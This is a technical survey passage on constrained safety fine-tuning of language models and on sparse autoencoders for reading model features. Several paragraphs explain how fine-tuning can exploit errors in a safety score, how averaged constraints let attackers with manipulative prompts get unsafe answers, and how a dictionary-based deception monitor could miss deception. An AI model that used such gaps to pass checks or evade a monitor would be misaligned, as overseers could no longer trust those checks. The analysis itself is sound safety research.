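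*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) reduces the memory needed to fine-tune a language model under a safety constraint. The method first trains a model with ordinary DPO to learn what makes a response helpful, then uses that model while training the final one under the constraint. This requires two trained models instead of three, and the paper proves bounds on both the lost reward and the constraint violation.

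*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged. It solves the same one-variable dual problem but applies the result when the model generates its responses. In principle, this avoids the question of whether any weights can represent p_λ. The method still has to approximate p_λ with limited computation for each response, and it relies on the same kind of scores.

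### An average can hide the worst responses

Even the exact solution of the two-response example gives the unsafe response 40% of the time. The constraint limits only an average over prompts and responses, so very safe answers to some prompts can compensate for dangerous answers to others.

Du and colleagues explain that it is hard to limit the harm score of every response, so earlier work limits only the expected score. This is a relaxation in the strict sense, because a model that meets the limit on every response also meets it on average. But fine-tuning again uses the relaxation's solution instead of its bound, and that solution may be a model that is unsafe much of the time.

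Huang and colleagues give an example of unsafe behavior that can remain after training. They asked the model with λ = 2, the strictest setting in their table, how to write a phishing email. It answered that this is illegal, but then described how such emails imitate real companies and frighten people into replying.

If the safety score were 1 for safe responses and 0 for unsafe ones, its average would be the share of safe responses, and the problem would still be convex over all distributions. If a developer required a share of 100%, the exact solution would be the unconstrained one with every unsafe response removed and the other probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. But a standard language model gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability, so no choice of weights would satisfy the constraint exactly.

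*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a harmful outcome instead of the average amount of harm. It tests a simpler alternating version of its method on news classification, film-review sentiment and school mathematics. The simpler version scored within 0.02 of the main method on utility in all three tasks, but the main method did less harm on news and mathematics.

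Limiting how often harm occurs still does not limit how severe it is. Suppose a model produces 1,000 responses, of which 999 have a harm score of 0 and one has a score of 900. The average score is 0.9, so the model passes if the limit on the average is 1. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. For the worst 1% of these responses, it is 90. If every response scored 0.9, the overall average would be the same, but the CVaR would be 0.9.

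This problem also occurs in practice, at least outside language models. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examined 38 runs that trained agents to navigate among hazards, using four families of constrained methods, and found substantial violations in the worst episodes. In further tests on navigation and locomotion tasks, the worst cases could be controlled when an agent could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and successful. Where safety and success conflict, a stricter constraint may only make the agent less useful.

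*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the constraint on average cost with one that applies at every cost level. The fine-tuned model must not exceed any level more often than the reference model does. This stops a developer from offsetting a few terrible responses with many good ones. But if one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses is catastrophic, the constraint allows the fine-tuned model the same rate.

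*Every Sample Counts* (2026) places a constraint on each training example. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows faster as the violation gets larger. In one test, this reduced the CVaR of the violation (its average over the worst cases) from 3.54 to 2.499. Some examples therefore still violated their constraints, and examples outside the training data have no constraint.

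### Errors in the safety score

The theory treats g as the true safety of a response, but in practice g comes from a model trained on human judgments. Huang and colleagues prove that if this model's score differences between pairs of reference responses have a root-mean-square error of at most ε, the true average safety falls short of the requirement by at most a constant times ε.

That constant can be large. Add a third response C to the example, with a reference probability of 0.1%, and let A and B share the rest equally. C is as helpful as A and just as unsafe, but the safety model mistakenly gives it a score of 1. Because C is so rare, ε is only about 0.04. Now set β to 0.1, as in the experiments, and again require an average safety score of 0.6. The exact solution is

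| Response | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A (unsafe) | 99.8% | 40% |
| B (safe) | 0.005% | 1.3% |
| C (unsafe, but scored as safe) | 0.2% | 58.7% |

The measured safety is 0.6 and the true safety is 0.013. The constraint moves most of the probability to C, because C seems both helpful and safe. Fine-tuning searches for high scores, so it can turn a rare error in the safety model into a common one.

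*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes two errors in the cost model of Safe RLHF, an earlier method for constrained fine-tuning. The cost model reacts more to alarming keywords than to the intent of a response. It also learned from comparisons between pairs of responses, which don't determine the threshold between safe and unsafe, so it can score a safe response as unsafe because it is slightly more harmful than another safe one.

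Huang and colleagues avoid part of the second problem by requiring an improvement over the reference model. If the safety model adds the same amount to every score for a given prompt, the improvement stays the same. But if the reference model is very unsafe, the fine-tuned model may remain unsafe even after a large improvement. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead trains its cost model on responses labeled harmful or harmless, and reports about 92% agreement with human judgments.

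### Prompts that differ from the training data

The average in the constraint also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model has an average safety score of 0.7 on ordinary prompts and 0 on a certain kind of manipulative prompt. If these manipulative prompts make up 1% of the training data, the average is 0.693 and the model meets a requirement of 0.6. An attacker who sends only manipulative prompts gets responses with an average score of 0. This would happen even if the convex problem were solved exactly and the score measured safety perfectly.

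Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, note that current alignment methods, including RLHF, often fail to guarantee that constraints hold outside the training distribution. They propose learning the constraints from good and bad examples so that a system can apply them in new situations. They tested this in a text-based navigation game whose danger zones changed, a far simpler setting than a conversation with a user trying to get around the rules.

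*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* tests models on 100 adversarial prompts but reports only how often one model's responses beat another's. A model can win most of these comparisons and still give many harmful answers.

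## Sparse dictionaries for reading a model's internal features

The safety scores in constrained fine-tuning measure only a model's responses. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model represents internally by breaking its activations into simpler parts. A common method uses a convex penalty and provably finds the right parts under certain conditions if the list of possible parts is known. In practice researchers also have to learn that list, which makes the problem nonconvex, and two training runs often produce different lists.

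### Activations as sums of features

At each layer, a language model represents every token of text as a list of numbers, its activations. The smallest version of GPT-2 uses 768 numbers. Many neurons, the individual positions in this list, don't stand for a single concept but respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A common explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. This is possible if each concept has its own direction in the 768-dimensional space and only a few concepts are present at once.

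An activation vector x is then approximately a sum of directions,

x ≈ z1d1 + z2d2 + … + zmdm,

in which most of the coefficients z are zero. The set of directions is the dictionary and the list of coefficients is the code. A feature is one of the directions, and it is active when its coefficient is not zero.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the most ambitious safety hope for this method: if researchers could list all of a model's features, they might be able to check properties such as "a model will never lie". *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) mentions less ambitious uses, such as overseeing a model or steering it by strengthening or suppressing a feature. A monitor for deception needs only a feature that is active whenever the model deceives someone, but ruling out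 deception altogether would also require knowing that the dictionary is complete.

### Counting active features

Suppose we already have the dictionary and want the code for one activation vector. We could look for the code with the fewest active features:

minimize the number of nonzero coefficients, subject to z1d1 + … + zmdm = x.

*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) explains that this problem is NP-hard in general. Trying every combination is impractical, since a dictionary of 12,288 directions has about 309 billion sets of three.

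The convex version replaces the count with the sum of absolute values, |z1| + … + |zm|, known as the L1 norm, which gives a linear program. If no coefficient is larger than 1 in absolute value, the sum is never larger than the count, so its minimum is a lower bound on the number of active features. But interpretability researchers want the code itself, so they use the convex problem's solution in place of the sparsest code. This solution can be the wrong code, with no indication that it is wrong.

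For example, the activation (1, 1, 0) is the sum of the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). This code has two active features and an L1 norm of 2. If the dictionary also contains (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (2/3, 1/3, −2/3) and (1/3, 2/3, −2/3), these three directions produce the same activation with coefficients of about 1.09, 0.27 and 0.27. That code has three active features but an L1 norm of about 1.64, so the convex problem does not return the sparser two-feature code.

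### When the convex version finds the right code

Such errors can't happen if the directions are different enough and few features are active. Let every direction have length 1, and let μ be the largest overlap, meaning the largest absolute dot product between two different directions. Bruckstein and colleagues present the following theorem. If x has a code with k active features and

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

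then this code is the only sparsest one and also the only one with the smallest L1 norm. Under this condition, a linear program solves the NP-hard problem exactly.

To prove this, suppose a second code produces the same x, and let e be the difference between the two codes. The directions weighted by e then add up to zero. Taking the dot product of this sum with direction i shows that |ei| is at most μ times the sum of the other entries' absolute values, so no entry can account for more than μ/(1 + μ) of the L1 norm of e. Switching to the second code can lower the code's L1 norm only at the k active features, and raises it wherever else e is nonzero. For the second code to have an equal or smaller L1 norm, those k entries must therefore account for at least half of the L1 norm of e. This requires kμ/(1 + μ) ≥ 1/2, or k ≥ (1 + 1/μ)/2.

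*Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) gives a sufficient condition that also applies to orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that adds one direction at a time.

The guarantee is weak for large dictionaries, because many directions in few dimensions cannot all be far apart. For m directions in n dimensions,

μ ≥ √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))).

With 768 dimensions and 12,288 directions, μ is at least about 0.035, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active features. Researchers typically allow more. The next table uses dictionaries for 768-dimensional activations from Nelson and colleagues, from Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, and from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*:

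| Model and source | Directions | Active features | Most that the guarantee could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Delisle and Tan | 3,072 | 64 | 16 |
| Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues | 4,096 | 40 | 15 |
| GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | 64 | 14 |

The numbers in the last column are for directions spread out as evenly as possible, but the directions in learned dictionaries are not. If just two directions have an overlap of 0.5, the guarantee covers only one active feature. Nelson and colleagues note that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, whose overlap is close to 1.

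However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Bruckstein and colleagues drew 200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with a largest overlap of 0.424. The guarantee covered only one active feature, but the L1 method recovered the true code with up to 26. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (Pfander, Rauhut and Tanner, 2015) reports experiments in which the L1 method succeeded with up to n/(2 ln n) active features in n dimensions, which would allow 57 active features in 768 dimensions.

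These results are for randomly drawn codes, whereas the theorem holds for every sufficiently sparse code. Features in a language model don't become active at random. Related concepts tend to occur together, and if their directions are also similar, a real code may be harder to recover than a random one with the same number of active features. The random-code results make recovery with 64 active features plausible, but no theorem here guarantees it for a learned dictionary.

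The theorem also assumes that the code reproduces x exactly. If we allow an error of length δ, the corresponding guarantee in Bruckstein and colleagues requires k below (1 + 1/μ)/4, which is at most 7 features in the example with 12,288 directions. Even then, it guarantees only that the code is close to the true one, and for k = 7 the two could be more than eight times δ apart.

### Shrinkage

Because a few directions rarely reproduce an activation exactly, researchers usually turn the L1 norm into a penalty:

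minimize ½|x − (z1d1 + … + zmdm)|² + λ(|z1| + … + |zm|).

For a fixed dictionary this is still a convex problem, but the penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero. If there is only one direction, with true coefficient a ≥ 0, we minimize ½(a − z)² + λ|z|. For positive z, the slope is z − a + λ, so the minimum is at z = a − λ, or at 0 if a is smaller than λ.

With λ = 0.2, a true value of 1 comes out as 0.8, 0.3 comes out as 0.1, and 0.15 comes out as 0, so weak features lose the largest share of their value. Each coefficient shrinks in the same way when several directions are at right angles to one another.

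*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this shrinkage can systematically distort the reconstructed activation. It could also cause a safety monitor to miss a weak but real signal. Once we know which features are active, we can re-estimate their coefficients without the penalty. That would restore the 0.8 to 1 but not bring back the feature that vanished. Lowering λ keeps more weak features, but also more features that only fit noise.

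### Learning the dictionary

Nobody knows a language model's dictionary in advance, so researchers learn the directions and their coefficients together from millions of activations. They fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise they could make the penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients.

The joint problem is nonconvex because the directions and coefficients are both unknown and are multiplied together. Suppose the data points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary contains these two directions. Swapping the directions, along with their coefficients, gives an equally good solution. Halfway between the two solutions, both directions are (0.5, 0.5) and all coefficients are 0.5, so both data points are reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5). The loss is therefore higher at the midpoint than at either solution, which is impossible for a convex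 function.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) shows that the problem has a convex version for extremely wide dictionaries. For any set of codes, a formula gives the best dictionary, so the dictionary's directions can be eliminated from the problem. The remaining loss is a convex function of Q, the table of dot products between the codes of each pair of data points. Because the codes' coefficients are non-negative, Q must be completely positive, which is the same convex constraint that Brown and colleagues used for exact verification.

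The only nonconvex part left is the limit on the number of directions. With N data points, this limit has no effect once the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 directions, so every local minimum in Q is then a global one.

That requirement is far from practical. Delisle and Tan used 5 million tokens, which would require 12.5 trillion directions, but their GPT-2 dictionary had 3,072. The convex problem is also intractable, as Brown and colleagues' program is. For a narrower dictionary, dropping the limit on its size gives a convex relaxation in the strict sense, whose minimum is a lower bound on the loss of any dictionary of that size. Dorrell also gives a test for a global optimum, which a locally optimal dictionary passes if its reconstruction error is at most λ for every data point.

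### What the best dictionary looks like

A globally optimal dictionary would not necessarily be useful. Suppose a dictionary represents the activation (1, 1) with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), for an L1 penalty of 2. A single direction pointing at (1, 1) would reduce the penalty to 1.41. If the dictionary has room for more directions, giving a combination of features its own direction therefore lowers the loss. Dorrell shows that, in the limit of a very wide dictionary, there is an optimal solution with one direction for each ray of data, where a ray is a straight line outward from a central point. Such a dictionary is more like an index of the training data than a list of concepts.

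A milder form of this happens in ordinary dictionaries, where a broad feature often splits into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. For example, a feature for base64-encoded text may split into separate features for its digits and letters. In a related effect called absorption, a feature for "words that start with S" may stay off for the word "short" because that word has its own feature.

Both effects follow from the L1 penalty. If "dog" is the direction (1, 0) and the extra detail that makes a dog a labrador is (0, 1), the activation for a labrador is (1, 1). Using a single "labrador" direction for this activation gives a smaller penalty than using both directions, so the "dog" feature stays off. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is, unless the two have the same direction. Splitting is therefore not evidence that the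 network itself lacks a general concept.

A monitor built on such a feature could miss important cases. If a dictionary has a general feature for deception and a separate one for deception about money, the general feature may be off when the model deceives someone about money.

Dorrell tested whether a trained GPT-2 dictionary satisfied this kind of optimality condition. On text like its training data, none of the 14 million pairs among 3,700 features violated the condition, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The dictionary therefore fits its training text well in this respect but may describe the model's activations poorly on other text.

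### One pass instead of an optimization

Finding the best code for each activation requires solving an optimization problem, which takes too long for billions of tokens. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces this step with an encoder that computes all the coefficients in one pass:

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc).

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together. The encoder calculates each coefficient from one weighted sum of the activations, regardless of which other features could explain the same activation.

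Suppose two of the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the first is active, with a coefficient of 1. If the encoder takes dot products, it also gives the second feature a value of 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 removes this false reading, but also removes real activations of that size. The encoder could instead use a vector for the second feature that is at right angles to the first direction. But in 768 dimensions, a vector can generally be at right angles to only 767 other directions, and the dictionary has thousands.

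Nelson and colleagues measured what this simplification does. They trained SAEs repeatedly from different random starting points and compared the codes. Their score is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one, so 1 means perfect agreement. They also computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, using the same learned dictionaries. The synthetic data came from a known dictionary of 4,096 random directions:

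| Data | Encoder | Reconstruction error | Agreement of the encoder's codes | Agreement with matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | One pass | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic | Five steps | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | One pass | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | Five steps | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

On the synthetic data, the one-pass encoder was the weak point. The learned dictionaries were similar, but a better method for finding codes produced much better agreement. An encoder that refines its codes in five steps almost completely solved the problem.

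The five-step encoder reduced the reconstruction error on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, but made the agreement worse. Nelson and colleagues conclude that, since the encoder can represent a good solution, the main remaining obstacle is finding one during training. It is also possible that real activations don't have a single sparse code to find.

### Encoders without shrinkage

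Most newer SAEs avoid or limit the L1 penalty to reduce shrinkage. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the TopK encoder avoids the penalty by keeping only the k largest coefficients. The JumpReLU encoder gives each feature a threshold, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. Its training loss, given in *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), penalizes the number of active features instead of their sizes.

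Suppose one direction has a true coefficient a, and the count penalty adds a fixed 0.02 for any nonzero coefficient. Leaving the feature out adds ½a² to the error, so the feature is kept when a is above 0.2. A coefficient of 1 is now recovered exactly, but one of 0.15 is still set to zero. The count penalty therefore corrects the sizes of the surviving features but can still miss weak ones.

*Jumping Ahead* (2024) describes a gated encoder as doing two calculations. One determines which features are active and the other determines how strongly, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows that the trained encoder is equivalent to one whose activation function has a jump. The jump helps when interference from other features produces false readings. To suppress false readings up to 1, an ordinary ReLU has to subtract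 1 from every reading, so a true reading of 2 becomes 1. An activation function with a jump at 1 suppresses the same false readings but leaves the true reading at 2.

All three encoders have disadvantages. TopK uses the same number of features for every token, whether it is a comma or a technical term. BatchTopK relaxes this by fixing only the average number over a batch. JumpReLU's count penalty, like the error count in classification, has no useful gradient, so training needs an approximation. The gated encoder needs a second set of calculations and an extra term in its loss.

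TopK and JumpReLU also lose the convexity that L1 has for a fixed dictionary, along with a way to choose between codes that have the same number of active features. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times (1, 0) plus 1.4 times (0, 1), and also the sum of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Both codes have two active features, but their L1 norms are 2.8 and 2, so an L1 penalty favors the second.

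### Do two runs find the same features?

If a model has one set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, for both the dictionary direction and the encoder weights. The runs shared 30% of their features for a TopK SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in none of the other eight.

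Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses meaningful features that another run finds, and finding interpretable features doesn't show that the dictionary is unique. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the nonconvexity of the training problem, which has many local optima. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs.

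Gerasimov and colleagues had a more favourable result with 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, where a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42%, because they used a different model and compared only the dictionary directions. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

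The unstable features mattered less to the model than the stable ones. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. As a group, they also lay in much the same subspace from run to run, so two runs may describe the same part of the activations with different axes.

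Delisle and Tan found a serious exception among the features that affect a model's predictions most. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, whereas 19 to 27 would be expected if the 50 were picked at random.

They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values at a few positions. These values can make a single direction account for most of the variation in the data. A TopK SAE can represent this direction with one feature of size c, or equally well with two features of size c that point 60 degrees to either side of it, because their sideways parts cancel. Different runs find different combinations. Removing one feature of such a pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions and makes the removed feature look important.

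The L1 norm is c for the single feature and 2c for the pair, so adding an L1 penalty should help. In GPT-2, it raised the share of the top 50 features that matched from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active features and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Delisle and Tan also compared types of encoder. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 features that matched in another run:

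| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

The TopK encoder also did well in Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variation. In the affected models, removing this direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the TopK figure to between 73% and 99.5%. But it barely changed the result for the dictionary as a whole, where between 44% and 68% of the features matched.

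These findings are consistent with those of Gerasimov and colleagues. The features that combine to represent the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary, and across all features, important ones were slightly more likely to reappear. But researchers often study the top features in such a ranking, where the problem is worst.

Codes can be unstable even when the dictionary is stable. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features. They also prove that the dictionary and codes are nearly unique if the reconstruction error is small for almost every input, the directions that are active together are close to perpendicular, and the data contains varied enough combinations of features. In their experiments with a standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, the agreement score for the codes was 0.398,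 which means that roughly 23 of the 40 active features in each code matched.

Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that the features are correct, because an objective can distort every run in the same way. Testing correctness directly requires data with a known dictionary. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, generated such data from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time. In theory, the true codes are almost certainly unique, so there was a correct answer to find. But the directions that a standard SAE learned had an average similarity of only 0.479 to the true ones, while an SAE that learns its features in a fixed order reached 0.814. On Gemma-2 2B, with 80 active features, the ordered SAE was more consistent only for the first features in its order, and its average agreement was lower than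 that of the comparison SAEs.

### Are a model's features sparse and linear?

All these methods assume that activations are sums of a few directions. The best evidence for this comes from several studies, cited by Dorrell, in which strengthening a feature changed a model's output in the expected way. SAEs also describe activations better than principal component analysis, a standard method that uses a set of perpendicular directions instead of a learned dictionary. Delisle and Tan found that, with the same number of active components, SAEs left less of the variation unexplained.

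But with 64 active features, the SAEs missed 12% to 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. The usual measure, the share of total variation explained, can be high despite this gap. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE missed 33% of this variation but explained 99.96% of the total, mostly because the dominant direction is so large and easy to reproduce. Anyone trying to show that a model has no feature for deception would have to rule out one in the unexplained part.

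Better methods can reduce the unexplained error, so not all of it is evidence against the assumption. Removing the dominant direction before training reduced the error for Qwen by a third, and Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder reduced it for Pythia-160M. It is unclear how much error would remain with an ideal SAE.

Other findings are harder to reconcile with sparse, linear features. Dorrell describes features in Gemma 2 that are active on 10% to 50% of the data, which is not sparse. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work arguing that some concepts take up several dimensions at once. For example, the day of the week could be represented as a position on a circle, and no pair of axes in the circle's plane is more correct than another. This would explain why the unstable features of different runs occupy the same subspace but point in different directions.

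Plausible explanations of individual features are weak evidence for the assumption. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite an experiment in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights still produced features with plausible explanations, although such models have learned nothing. Steering is a better test because it can show that a direction influences the output, but it can't show that the model's other activations are also sums of such directions.

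Sparsity in the learned codes does not show that the model itself uses separate features. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle. Dorrell's result for very wide dictionaries implies that an optimal dictionary could have a separate direction for each time in the data. It would appear to contain features for "3 pm" and "4 pm", each rarely active and easy to interpret, even though the model represents a single continuous quantity.
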